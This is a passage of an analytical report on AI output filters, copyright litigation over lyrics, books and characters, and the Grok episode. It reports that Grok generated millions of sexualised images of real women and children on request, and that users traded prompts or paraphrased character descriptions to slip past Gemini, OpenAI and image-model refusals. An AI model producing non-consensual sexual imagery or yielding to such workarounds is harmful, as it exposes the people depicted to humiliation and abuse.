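Light rewording cannot easily explain why passages of several thousand words were not blocked. A filter with these bestsellers in its index should have caught them, which suggests that the companies did not consistently check replies against such an index, if they checked at all. With open-weight models, no service checks the replies. Ahmed and colleagues note that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce entire copyrighted books.

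Some larger claims are doubtful. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper, reported that models can reproduce up to 85–90% of a book, and people preparing lawsuits asked Cooper about citing it. Cooper objects that this figure includes matches as short as five words, found anywhere in the book, in output roughly 100 times as long as the book. The paper also reports unbroken passages of hundreds of words, which Cooper accepts as genuine. Cooper co-wrote the study behind the table and has a stake in how the field measures memorisation, but a five-word match is weak evidence. Cooper adds that even genuine extraction does not show that anyone would use the output instead of buying the book, which copyright law treats as a separate question.

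### The music publishers' case against Anthropic

Concord, Universal and ABKCO sued Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in October 2023 over the lyrics to 500 songs, since reduced to 499. They asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending trial, requiring Anthropic to keep its safeguards against reproducing lyrics and to stop training new models on their lyrics.

The two sides settled the first request, and the court approved their agreement in January 2025. Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025) requires Anthropic to maintain its existing safeguards and apply consistent ones to new models and products. Anthropic may change the safeguards as long as the changes do not "materially diminish" their efficacy. If the publishers report a leak, Anthropic must investigate and then say in writing how it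 will fix the problem or that it will not. The publishers can also go back to the judge.

The order lets a court enforce a restriction that Anthropic had adopted voluntarily, so the company can no longer drop it at will. Publishers have a procedure for reporting leaks, but a critic whose review the filter blocks has none, and Anthropic takes a legal risk if it loosens the filter to let more quotations through. Universal said that the order was "effectively acknowledging the merits of our claims" about outputs, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music, Concord Music, ABKCO welcome court-approved guardrails in Anthropic AI dispute*. The order's text contradicts that, since it disclaims any admission of liability and leaves the dispute over training open.

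In March 2025, Judge Eumi Lee refused the publishers' second request, which was to bar Anthropic from training on their lyrics. TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies* reports that she thought an injunction covering a growing catalogue would be hard to enforce. She also found that the publishers' evidence of harm to their reputation mostly concerned outputs, which the agreed safeguards already covered. The filter had made it harder for the publishers to get further court orders before trial.

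The filter later helped the publishers' case. They alleged that Anthropic received a notice whenever the filter detected a user asking for lyrics. In October 2025, Judge Lee held that this, if true, gave Anthropic "actual knowledge of specific acts of infringement", as Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic must face music publishers' copyright claims after Judge denies dismissal motion* reports. She let the claims that Anthropic was responsible for its users' infringement go ahead. On that reasoning, a developer that monitors its outputs is easier to sue than one that doesn't. The *Cox* decision of March 2026 largely removed this perverse incentive not to monitor, since knowledge alone no longer makes a company liable for contributory infringement. The following month, the publishers moved to drop both of their claims over users' infringement. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee stays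 Concord Music v. Anthropic I 90 days* (2026) reports that the judge paused the case partly because of the resulting complications.

The main remaining question is whether Anthropic itself infringed. In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), the publishers say Claude gave exact or nearly exact lyrics to all 499 songs when asked directly, and sometimes gave lyrics to people who had not asked for them. They describe Anthropic's safeguards as "after-the-fact". Both sides accept that Claude should not recite whole songs. The motion quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who thinks "everyone agrees the models shouldn't be verbatim outputting copyrighted content".

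According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), Anthropic responds that whoever writes the prompt makes the copy, and that the publishers' own agents wrote many of the prompts in evidence. It adds that it has long used safeguards and has strengthened them. The publishers reply that a company that gives an investigator a copy has still made one, and that blaming users would punish people for lyrics they never requested. This last argument is persuasive for unrequested lyrics, but it does not apply to someone who types a song's title and asks for the words.

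Anthropic says that the lyrics entered its training data with ordinary web text, that learning from them is fair use, and that it has no particular need for them. According to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026), the publishers respond that this last point defeats the fair-use defence, and that Claude's recitation of the lyrics shows why Anthropic copied them.

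At a hearing on October 21, 2026, Judge Lee appeared open to the fair-use defence and said "mash-up" lyrics might qualify (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). At a later hearing, she called Anthropic's fair-use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). She had not announced a decision by early December.

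The same publishers filed a second suit in January 2026 over more than 20,000 songs, alleging that Anthropic had also downloaded lyrics from pirate libraries. Anthropic objected that the complaint lacked "even a single example" of an infringing output, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026). In November the judge dismissed claims against the company and Amodei but let the publishers amend them, as Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports. The lack of an example may mean that the safeguards now work, or only that the publishers concentrated on the piracy claims. BMG also sued Anthropic in March 2026, and Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell followed in August.

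### What a filter is worth in court

GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics to nine well-known songs. In November 2025, the regional court ruled mostly in GEMA's favour. It found that the models' parameters contained the lyrics, which made the models infringing copies, and that ChatGPT made further copies when it reproduced them in its answers. It held OpenAI responsible for those answers, not the users, whose prompts had been very simple. German law allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, but the court held that this exception does not cover keeping the lyrics in a model.

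If the parameters are themselves an infringing copy, an output filter cannot make the model lawful, because the copy exists even if no one can extract it. A filter would still make memorisation harder to prove, since GEMA proved what the models had memorised from their outputs. OpenAI's appeal was pending in January 2026.

American judges have treated filters as part of the fair-use analysis. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, decided on June 23, 2025, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use. He noted that Anthropic had placed software between the model and its users to block infringing text, and that the authors who sued did not claim any such text had reached users. He wrote that they would have "a different case" if it had. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on training, against thirteen authors. Meta had trained its Llama models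 not to recite books, and the authors' expert could get the models to reproduce no more than about 50 words from any of their books.

Both rulings therefore relied partly on a lack of evidence that the models reproduced the plaintiffs' books. A few months later, Ahmed and colleagues obtained nearly all of two copyrighted novels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was selling when Alsup ruled. The novels were not by the *Bartz* plaintiffs, so the ruling may still have been right about their books. But the result gives future plaintiffs a reason to test a developer's filter before accepting that it works.

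The US Copyright Office took a similar approach in a preliminary report on AI training, released in May 2025. Copying an entire work normally counts against fair use, but the Office thought it should count for less where a developer effectively prevents its model from producing protected material. It did not treat filters as a complete defence, because a model can also harm authors by flooding the market with competing works that don't copy anyone's sentences. Chhabria thought this harm could often defeat a fair-use defence, though the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* had offered too little evidence of it.

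Under this approach, a filter helps a developer most if it is working before anyone sues. But judges consider only the copying it prevents, because a critic whose quotation it blocks is not a party to the case.

### The European code of practice

The same issue came up when the European Union was drafting a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers can sign the code voluntarily and use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The second draft, from December 2024, asked them to make "best efforts" to prevent overfitting, which here means training a model so closely on particular works that it reproduces them. This was meant to reduce the risk that systems built on the model would produce infringing output "identical or recognizably similar" to those works.

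De Cock (2025), a lobbyist whose clients include technology companies, objected in *From Upload to Output Filters* that this wording could require output filters. She argued that such filters threaten quotation and parody because they act before anyone has used the text. She also thought that "recognizably similar" went beyond copyright law, since two texts can be alike by coincidence or for lawful reasons, and that it might lead developers to block imitations of a style. She wanted the measure deleted and, like Willems, would leave private outputs alone and apply existing law when someone publishes them.

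The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice narrowed its rule on infringing output during drafting. Under the third draft, from March 2025, signatories would have had to make "reasonable efforts" to stop models from memorising works to the point of repeatedly producing infringing output. Under the final text, published in July 2025, they must use "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to keep models from reproducing protected training content "in an infringing manner". They must also forbid infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, warn users against such uses in the documentation.

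The reply to De Cock is that the final clause protects lawful quotation and parody, because neither reproduces anything in an infringing manner. The clause also does not mention filters. A developer could instead remove duplicate texts from the training data, which makes memorisation less likely and would not stop a critic from quoting a line she supplies herself.

This answers the complaint about similarity but only part of the complaint about context. A developer that chooses a filter will still have to decide what is infringing without knowing what the text is for. The code, much like the order in the Anthropic case, lets rights holders complain to the developer but gives users no equivalent. EU law treats people who post on platforms better. As De Cock points out, its rules on upload filters require platforms to keep lawful content available.

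### Whether clean outputs are enough

Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that even a perfect filter would not cure unlawful training. They imagine a model whose outputs are statistically identical to those of a model that never saw the protected works. Its developer would still be liable, they say, because the infringement was complete when the developer copied the works, just as a thief who returns the goods has still stolen them. The parameters may also count as a continuing copy. Contracts or website terms may have forbidden the copying even if copyright law allows it. The developer also keeps what it gained, including the licence fees it saved and a head start over competitors.

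The argument is sound if the training was unlawful, but the paper assumes that it was, and the courts in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* held that training was fair use on the facts of each case. If training is fair use, there is no infringement to cure. Fair use depends partly on the copying's purpose and market effect, and a model's outputs are evidence of both. The paper replies that models compete with the works they learn from, and that training without permission deprives owners of licence fees. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both rejected the licence-fee argument, and only Chhabria took the competition argument seriously.

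The paper's argument is stronger for pirated copies. Alsup held that fair use did not excuse Anthropic's permanent library of pirated books, although he had ruled that the training was fair use and nobody had alleged infringing outputs. An output filter would not have helped Anthropic against that claim, which it later settled with the authors for $1.5 billion.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also think that outputs get too much attention, but they are more concerned with economic harm than legal liability. They wrote *Generative AI's end-run around copyright won't be resolved by the courts* soon after the New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 over near-verbatim copies of its articles. They considered such copying easy to prevent with a filter that checks each reply against a web search index as the model writes it. They also doubted that many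 people would use a chatbot to get round a newspaper's paywall. In their view, the Times loses more when ChatGPT answers an ordinary question with facts that the newspaper's reporters uncovered, without copying their sentences. If the Times won only on outputs, companies would add filters and carry on training as before.

The fix has been harder than they expected, or at least less of a priority. More than a year and a half later, three of the four models that Ahmed and colleagues tested could reproduce most of a *Harry Potter* novel. A researcher commenting on the article had warned that filters would work worst for obscure works, such as those of a little-known wildlife photographer. The *Harry Potter* results are worse than that objection predicted, because few books are easier to include in a filter's index.

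Music publishers now complain about the new songs Claude writes as well as the existing lyrics it recites. They give the example of an advertiser who asks Claude for a jingle instead of paying a lyricist. A filter that checks for matches with protected lyrics would let the jingle through because it copies no protected line, so a rule against reciting old lyrics does little for the songwriter who loses that commission.

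Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI companies would probably go out of business immediately if they had to license all their training data. Nobody has tested that, but licensing on a smaller scale has proved practical. The publishers say they have licensed their works to many AI companies, and Universal and Warner have signed deals with the music generator Udio after suing it. These deals are between large companies, and a songwriter without a publisher would have far more trouble getting one.

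## Copyrighted characters and performers' likenesses

Copyrighted characters are harder to filter than song lyrics, because a filter can search for a song's words, but no fixed set of pixels identifies Bart Simpson. An artist can age him, draw him from behind or build him out of Lego, and the result may still infringe, because copyright protects a distinctive character as well as the individual drawings. Whether a picture is too similar is a matter of degree. Copying a style is generally lawful, so anyone may draw a new family in the style of *The Simpsons*. But yellow skin and bulging eyes are features of both Bart and the style, so it is hard for a filter to block one and allow the other.

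### Drawing a character without the name

Image models also draw characters that the prompt doesn't name. He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, found that the prompt "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Nintendo's Mario. This is probably because such words often appear beside Mario's name in the captions of training pictures.

One study tested 50 well-known characters, using another AI model to judge whether each appeared. Its main image model drew about 30 of them when given their names and about 24 when given 60-word descriptions without the names. Twenty keywords that often occur near a character's name in captions were better at producing the character than a full description. DALL·E 3 refused prompts with names but drew some of the same characters from descriptions.

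He and colleagues then imitated DALL·E's prompt rewriting, which cut the number of copyrighted characters in the output from 30 to 14. The number did not fall further because a rewritten prompt could still describe the character. The one for Mario dropped his name but asked for a man with a bushy moustache, a red cap and blue overalls.

Exclusion lists, or negative prompts, did less by themselves, leaving about 21 of the 50 characters at best, but they made rewriting much more effective. An image generator of this kind starts with random noise and removes some of it at each step. At every step it makes one estimate of the noise guided by the prompt and another guided by a list of things to avoid, and combines them:

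estimate = avoid + *w* × (prompt − avoid)

When *w* is greater than 1, the combined estimate moves past the prompt's own estimate, away from the list. With "Mario" and ten associated keywords on the list, the generator moves away from the red cap as it draws the plumber. With both prompt rewriting and exclusion, about 4 of the 50 characters still appeared. On the study's one video model, the two methods reduced the number only from 28 to 11.

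The pictures still matched the prompts, but He and colleagues measured this by general traits, such as whether a request for Mickey Mouse produced a cartoon mouse. Such a picture suits someone who wants any cartoon mouse but is useless for making fun of Disney. The developer must also identify the character a prompt describes before the method can exclude that character. *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization* (2024) went further by favouring the most generic picture, which left at most 6.6% of named characters recognisable.

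In the latest test, *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026), Hoag, Modas and colleagues tried 201 characters, celebrities and logos on fourteen models in March 2026. On average, about 50% of prompts that named the subject produced a recognisable result, compared with 27–28% of prompts that only described it. The three open-weight models refused no prompts. Among commercial models, Stability AI's refused about 1% of prompts and Amazon's Titan Image G2 refused about 50%. Two Amazon models and one from Runway refused nearly every prompt that named a character or celebrity, but they refused descriptions far less often.

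These percentages are rough. On a set of hand-labelled pictures, the program that looked for characters, faces and logos was right only 68% of the time, and its scores imply that about four in ten of the pictures it flagged were flagged wrongly. Its error rate on the generated pictures was probably lower, since it flagged fewer than a third of those drawn from descriptions. The researchers work for Sony, which has its own characters to protect. Every prompt was meant to produce protected material, so the test doesn't measure how often these services refuse requests for unprotected material.

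Instead of describing the character, users can also upload a picture of it for a video model to animate. According to *Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos* (2026), researchers have studied this method much less. Removing Mario from the training data would not prevent it, because the user supplies his image.

### Sora 2's changing rules

OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that makes video with sound, on September 30, 2025, along with an app for sharing the videos. Living people had to opt in before anyone could put them in a video, but users could include copyrighted characters unless the rights holders opted out. eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2* describes early videos of SpongeBob, Pikachu and Mario, including one of SpongeBob giving a speech as a dictator.

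An opt-out rule allows a character to be used unless the owner objects, whereas copyright law normally requires the owner's permission first. Users could use almost any famous character, while owners got publicity they had not asked for and had to do the work of objecting. Talent agencies and studios warned their clients to opt out, according to Cartoon Brew, but a cartoonist without an agent might not have known that opting out was necessary. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios, said that preventing infringement was OpenAI's responsibility.

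OpenAI relented within three days. In *Sora update #1*, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, promised rights holders control "similar to the opt-in model for likeness", including the power to block a character's use entirely. He also planned to share revenue with owners who allowed their characters to appear. He wrote that many rights holders were excited about "interactive fan fiction", though he named none, and warned that some forbidden videos would still get through.

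This change gave owners control by default. Users lost the characters whose owners refused permission, and under a true opt-in rule they would also lose those whose owners never answered. For example, the heirs of a defunct animation studio may not know that they own its characters, so nobody is likely to give permission to use them.

In December 2025, Disney agreed to let Sora's users make videos with more than 200 of its characters for three years, and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. According to Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman*, the licence also covered costumes, props, vehicles and settings, as well as still pictures made in ChatGPT. It excluded actors' faces and voices. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that the deal was entirely in stock warrants (rights to buy shares), with no cash licensing fee. The deal would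 have let fans use Mickey Mouse again, but on Disney's terms, and a company that licenses its characters has little reason to allow videos that mock it.

On March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora. Disney's team had learned of the decision the evening before, half an hour after a joint meeting about a Sora project. A person familiar with the matter called it "a big rug-pull", according to Reuters' *OpenAI announces to shut down AI video app Sora* (2026). Users lost both the tool and the licensed characters, and Disney lost its expected stake because the partnership ended before its investment was complete.

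OpenAI said it was closing Sora because it needed to focus as demand for computing power grew, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). OpenAI did not mention copyright in its explanation, so the closure is poor evidence that the studios defeated Sora or that its restrictions drove users away.

Sora may return for professionals. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported that OpenAI was in talks with a start-up co-founded by Jeffrey Katzenberg, the former head of DreamWorks Animation. The two companies had not settled the terms, and it was unclear whether the start-up would get the model's parameters, according to Yang's *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (2026), a summary on the Chinese site DoNews.

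### Performers and their estates

Copyright does not protect a face or a voice, so American performers rely mainly on the right of publicity, a set of varying state laws against using someone's identity without permission, usually for commercial purposes. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 expressly covers voices. It also applies to companies that supply a tool whose primary purpose is to produce a person's likeness without authorisation, but a general video generator probably does not meet that description. California lets heirs sue over unauthorised digital replicas of dead performers in films and recordings, with exceptions that include satire and parody. Separate laws cover sexual images.

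Sora 2's opt-in rule gave living performers more protection than many of these laws, but it did not always work. The actor Bryan Cranston complained to his union, SAG-AFTRA, after users generated his face and voice without his consent. In October 2025, OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards. It also joined the union in supporting the NO FAKES Act, a proposed federal law on digital replicas.

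The opt-in rule did not cover the dead. OpenAI thought there were strong free-speech reasons to allow videos of historical figures, but it blocked depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate objected to disrespectful videos, and it then let other estates request the same. This policy helps grieving families, but it also lets heirs decide whether a teacher can generate a scene from the civil rights movement.

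Some of the harm has little to do with commerce. Zelda Williams, the daughter of the comedian Robin Williams, publicly asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father. A right-of-publicity suit is a poor remedy for a stranger's private message, and she would have to sue each sender. Blocking his likeness in AI video generators would spare her most of the videos at once.

Faces also seem harder than costumes to produce from a description. In a small set of examples from Hoag and colleagues' test, 40 of 56 prompts for Wonder Woman produced a recognisable result, compared with 19 of 56 for the actor Daniel Craig. The models refused prompts for Craig less often, so refusals do not explain the difference. Vague descriptions may be one reason, since many men have dark hair and a strong jaw. Developers may also have removed celebrities from the training data.

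### The studios' suits against Midjourney

OpenAI changed Sora's rules under pressure before any court ruled on them. Midjourney did not give in to pressure, and Disney and Universal sued. According to IPWatchdog's *Disney and Universal Become Latest to Sue Midjourney Over Generative AI Service* (2025), they allege that Midjourney could have controlled its training data or users' prompts, or added technical protection, and that it failed to respond to their letters. Piracy Monitor's *Piracy is Piracy* reports that the studios also say Midjourney already blocks violence and nudity and that rival services have copyright safeguards. Warner Bros. filed a similar suit in September 2025, and the court has combined the cases.

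Hoag and colleagues did not test Midjourney, but their results support the studios on one point. If Amazon and Runway can refuse nearly every named character, Midjourney probably could too. The comparison with nudity is less convincing, because a filter can detect nudity from the picture alone, while infringement can also depend on how someone uses the picture.

Midjourney argues in its defence that it cannot know whether a picture infringes unless the copyright owner notifies it and there is information about how someone is using the picture, according to Communications Daily's *Studios Cannot Have It Both Ways AI Firm Says* (2025). Laughing Place, a Disney fan site, quotes Midjourney's list of lawful reasons to draw the studios' characters, which includes non-commercial fan art and social criticism, and its claim that "Plaintiffs seek to stifle them all." The argument is reasonable for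 a caricature of Elsa from *Frozen*, but weaker for one of the prompts in the complaint, which named the film and asked for Elsa singing in front of an ice castle. Ignorance is also not a defence to direct infringement, although it can affect the damages.

Midjourney also accuses the studios of hypocrisy, saying that "many dozens" of its subscribers have Disney or Universal email addresses, according to PetaPixel's *Midjourney Accuses Disney of Trying 'Have It Both Ways' with AI* (2025). In June 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the studios to hand over some data on their own use of AI but rejected Midjourney's broader requests, as Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* reports. Use by studio employees would help to show that Midjourney has legitimate uses, but not that it may give people outside the studios pictures of Elsa.

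The studios have avoided a weakness in the authors' cases against Anthropic and Meta, where the judges had little or no evidence of infringing outputs. Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) notes that the studios focus on the pictures and videos users receive, though they also object to the training. Their complaint prints Midjourney's pictures beside the studios' own.

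The two sides are still exchanging evidence. Under an order of September 29, 2026, Midjourney must give the studios' lawyers a complete copy of the data behind versions 4 to 8 of its image model and its video model, and someone from the company must swear that nothing is missing. PayAuthors reported in mid-October that the judge had not yet ruled on Midjourney's request to dismiss the contributory infringement claim. Midjourney's users can still generate copyrighted characters, an ability Sora's users lost within days. After more than a year, the studios still have no ruling on whether the pictures infringe.

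The related suit against the Chinese company MiniMax has survived an attempt to have it dismissed. Even if the studios win, they may have trouble enforcing a judgment against a company based in Shanghai, unless it has American assets or wants to keep its American customers.

In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court in China held an AI service liable for generating pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. It awarded only 10,000 yuan, about $1,400. The main effect of the lawsuit was to restrict the service's output, because the court also ordered the company to filter prompts so that ordinary requests would no longer produce Ultraman.

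### Fan art and parody

Fans drew other people's characters long before AI could. Some of their work is fair use and some probably infringes, but owners rarely sue. The legal scholar Tim Wu called it "tolerated use" when an owner knows about an infringement and does nothing. Owners have reason to tolerate fan art because it keeps audiences interested, suing fans looks bad, and under U.S. law owners do not lose their copyright by ignoring infringements.

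Paramount tolerated *Star Trek* fan films for decades. In 2015 it sued the makers of *Axanar*, who had raised more than $1 million. The judge rejected their fair-use defence, and the parties then settled. During the case, Paramount published guidelines saying it would not object to amateur productions that run up to 30 minutes, raise no more than $50,000 and make no profit.

An image service cannot apply rules like these when someone types "Spock", because the rules concern what the fan does later. It can only allow the character or refuse him. Suppose 10,000 fans ask for Spock in a month and Paramount would object to 20 of the pictures. Paramount could enforce its copyright by writing to those 20 fans. If the service blocks the name instead, it also refuses the other 9,980 fans, whose pictures Paramount would have ignored.

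Studios can reply that tolerating fan art never gave fans a right to make it. An owner who may sue a fan may also ask an AI developer not to help her, and she can still draw the character by hand. Tolerance also made sense when a drawing took an evening and earned nothing. Midjourney charges a subscription and produces a picture in seconds, so an owner might reasonably object to the company while still tolerating the fan.

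Blocking copyrighted characters is a good way to handle fan art that infringes, even though fans lose something they valued. It works badly for parody, because the law often permits parody without the owner's consent. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), the US Supreme Court held that even a commercial parody can be fair use. But parodists do not always win. In 1978 an appeals court ruled for Disney against the Air Pirates, underground cartoonists who had drawn Mickey Mouse in stories about sex and drugs, because they had copied more than their parody needed. Both courts could examine the finished work, whereas a filter blocks a drawing of Mickey before there is any work to examine.

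Some artists want developers to block more, including imitations of styles that copyright does not protect. Greg Rutkowski, a Polish fantasy illustrator, complained in 2022 that so many people were using his name in prompts that imitations were crowding out his own work in online searches. The next version of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, imitated him less well, which annoyed many users. In 2023, one of them published an add-on that restored his style. Rutkowski has to rely on developers' restrictions, which users of open-weight models can undo. Hoag and colleagues also favour such restrictions, but they say that developers should still license training data or let artists choose whether to take part.

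YouTube offers a model for keeping some of copyright owners' old tolerance of fan works. Scientific American's *Marilyn Monroe in Game of Thrones?* compares Sora with early YouTube, which was full of infringing videos until a lawsuit pushed it to fingerprint uploads. When YouTube's system finds a match, the owner can block the video, collect its advertising revenue or leave it alone, so the owner can look at a fan's work before deciding whether to tolerate it. But automated matching can flag lawful parodies, and it works better on copied footage than on new drawings of a character.

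Disney has moved in this direction since Sora closed. In August 2026, it agreed to let TikTok creators make videos from hundreds of its films and series, starting in the United States. The videos will also appear on Disney+, according to a column on DoNews, 超聚焦's *奥特曼没实现的迪士尼梦，被张一鸣做了* (2026). The agreement gives fans permission they never had and Disney a supply of short videos. But it covers existing footage, so it does not help a fan who wants to put Bart Simpson in a new scene.

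## Sexual images of real people

Shavell's tests favour advance control of sexual images made without the subject's consent. Nudification means using AI to make a picture that appears to show a real, identifiable person undressed. OpenAI, Google and Meta had their chatbots decline such requests, though users sometimes got round the refusals. Elon Musk's company xAI restrained its chatbot, Grok, much less.

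### Grok on X

Grok has its own account on X, the social network that xAI also owned. Users could ask the account to alter someone's photograph, and it posted the result publicly. X introduced a feature for editing real photographs on December 29, 2025, according to an Independent article carried by Newswav. Two days later, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, and users rushed to try the feature on other people. Many asked Grok to undress women and children or put them in sexual poses.

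Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the next nine. Some of the women in the images were actresses or influencers, and others seemed to be ordinary users of X. On January 5, one woman wrote "Immediately delete this" about a sexualised picture of herself.

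X responded on January 9 (January 8, according to the Times) by limiting Grok's image creation on X to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, but subscribers could still ask Grok to undress a colleague. On January 14, X added technical blocks and said it would no longer let anyone use Grok's account to make images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis.

### Counting the images

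The most widely quoted figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, which took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok made in the eleven days from December 29. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised. Applying that share to all 4.6 million images gives an estimate of about 3 million.

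The sample also included 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children. Each sampled image represents about 230 others, which gives an estimate of about 23,000. Because this estimate is based on only 101 images, the true number could be anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000 due to sampling error alone, even if every image was classified correctly. The 65% figure is based on 12,995 images, so its sampling error is less than one percentage point.

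Classification is a bigger problem than sampling error. The Center used AI to help sort the images, and it counted a picture as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in a fluid meant to look sexual. That definition would include Musk's picture of himself in a bikini. The images also don't show what the user asked for or whether the person pictured agreed. The Center would count a bikini picture the same way whether a woman asked Grok to make it from her own selfie or her former boyfriend did so to humiliate her. The figure of 3 million is therefore not a count of non-consensual nudes, though Grok did make a great many pictures that their subjects never wanted.

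The Times counted only sexualised images of women, while the Center's figure also included men and children. The Times used one AI model to find women in 525,000 of Grok's images from the first week of January and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. It concluded that at least 41% of all the images Grok posted, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women. A third study, by the research group AI Forensics, examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week ending January 1. Computer Weekly reports that 53% contained people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. The proportions differ, partly because the three studies counted different things, but none of the studies found that sexualised images were rare.

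A refusal would have stopped many of the people who used Grok in this way, which weakens the objection that a restriction merely sends determined users elsewhere. Most of these people had probably never visited a forum for fake sexual images of real people. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest such forums, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok posted far more images in nine days than the forum had collected in years, although the comparison is loose because the forum's videos were more explicit than most of Grok's pictures and took more work to make.

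### Whether the blocks held

After January 14, Grok's account largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis, but it still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new block did not cover Grok's separate app or website, where users could still make sexual images in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* says the app reportedly still "digitally undresses" real people.

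Reuters tested Grok twice. In the second test it still generated sexualised images in 29 cases, according to The Independent. The rate was lower than in the first test, but Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed something or whether the difference was chance. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts. They also gave the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, which all declined to produce any images and typically warned against making them without consent.

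The comparison makes it hard to argue that xAI lacked the technology to refuse. A more likely explanation, from Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), is that xAI put little effort into safety. Internal documents reportedly show that the team responsible for preventing major harms from Grok had two or three people for most of 2025, when Grok had tens of millions of users. Vergnolle thinks xAI removed its safeguards, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value.

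People also got around other developers' restrictions. In December 2025, before the surge on X, WIRED reported that people were using Google's and OpenAI's tools to turn photographs of clothed women into bikini pictures. *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) describes a Reddit thread, since deleted, in which users traded prompts for getting Gemini to do this. In OpenAI's tests of its 2026 image model, prompts designed to break its rules sometimes succeeded. In early January, a simple request was enough on X, while users of Google's and OpenAI's tools had to find a prompt that worked.

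### What counts as exposure

All these restrictions depend on someone's idea of what a picture should not reveal. X's January rule named bikinis, and Grok continued to generate images of people in leotards. The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted swimwear as sexualised, while legislators have mostly banned images of nudity and sex acts. In one case WIRED verified, a user posted a photograph of a woman in a sari and asked others to remove her clothes. A bikini picture might embarrass that woman far more than it would someone who posts her own beach photographs.

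The same problem arises if a man asks a chatbot to remove the hijab from a photograph of a classmate who always covers her hair in public, and then sends the result to her family. She may feel as exposed by the picture as another student would by a nude, but a rule written around breasts and genitals permits it because it shows neither. A developer that considers only the other student when writing its rules would therefore give the classmate less protection.

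A developer could forbid users to remove any garment a person has chosen to wear. That would protect a classmate from being undressed in a picture, but it would also stop a shopper from seeing how a T-shirt looks in place of her coat. The developer also doesn't know whether the user is the person in the photograph. A court, or a moderator reading a complaint, can ask the woman in the picture how it affected her. This is one of the few advantages of judging sexual images after they are made, and it matters most for pictures that fall short of nudity.

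### Regulators and X

Several governments responded while Grok was still making the pictures. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on January 5 and set a deadline of January 9 (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). Indonesia blocked access to Grok on January 10, and Malaysia followed a day later. Both restored access within about a month, after X promised better safeguards. A national block works quickly and requires no finding about any particular picture, but it also prevents harmless uses of Grok, such as getting help with algebra.

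On January 12, Ofcom opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content and protect users from it. Ofcom (2026) called X's blocks of January 14 "a welcome development" but kept the investigation open. The regulator can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) describes the case as of mid-October, nine months later. Ofcom was still gathering evidence and had not issued a provisional notice, which would tell X which duties it appeared to have broken. During the investigation, Ofcom found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes see pornography on X. X fixed the fault as soon as Ofcom raised it, and Ofcom then dropped that part of the case to concentrate on illegal content. The fix had little to do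 with Grok, but it suggests that an investigation can change a company's conduct without reaching a decision.

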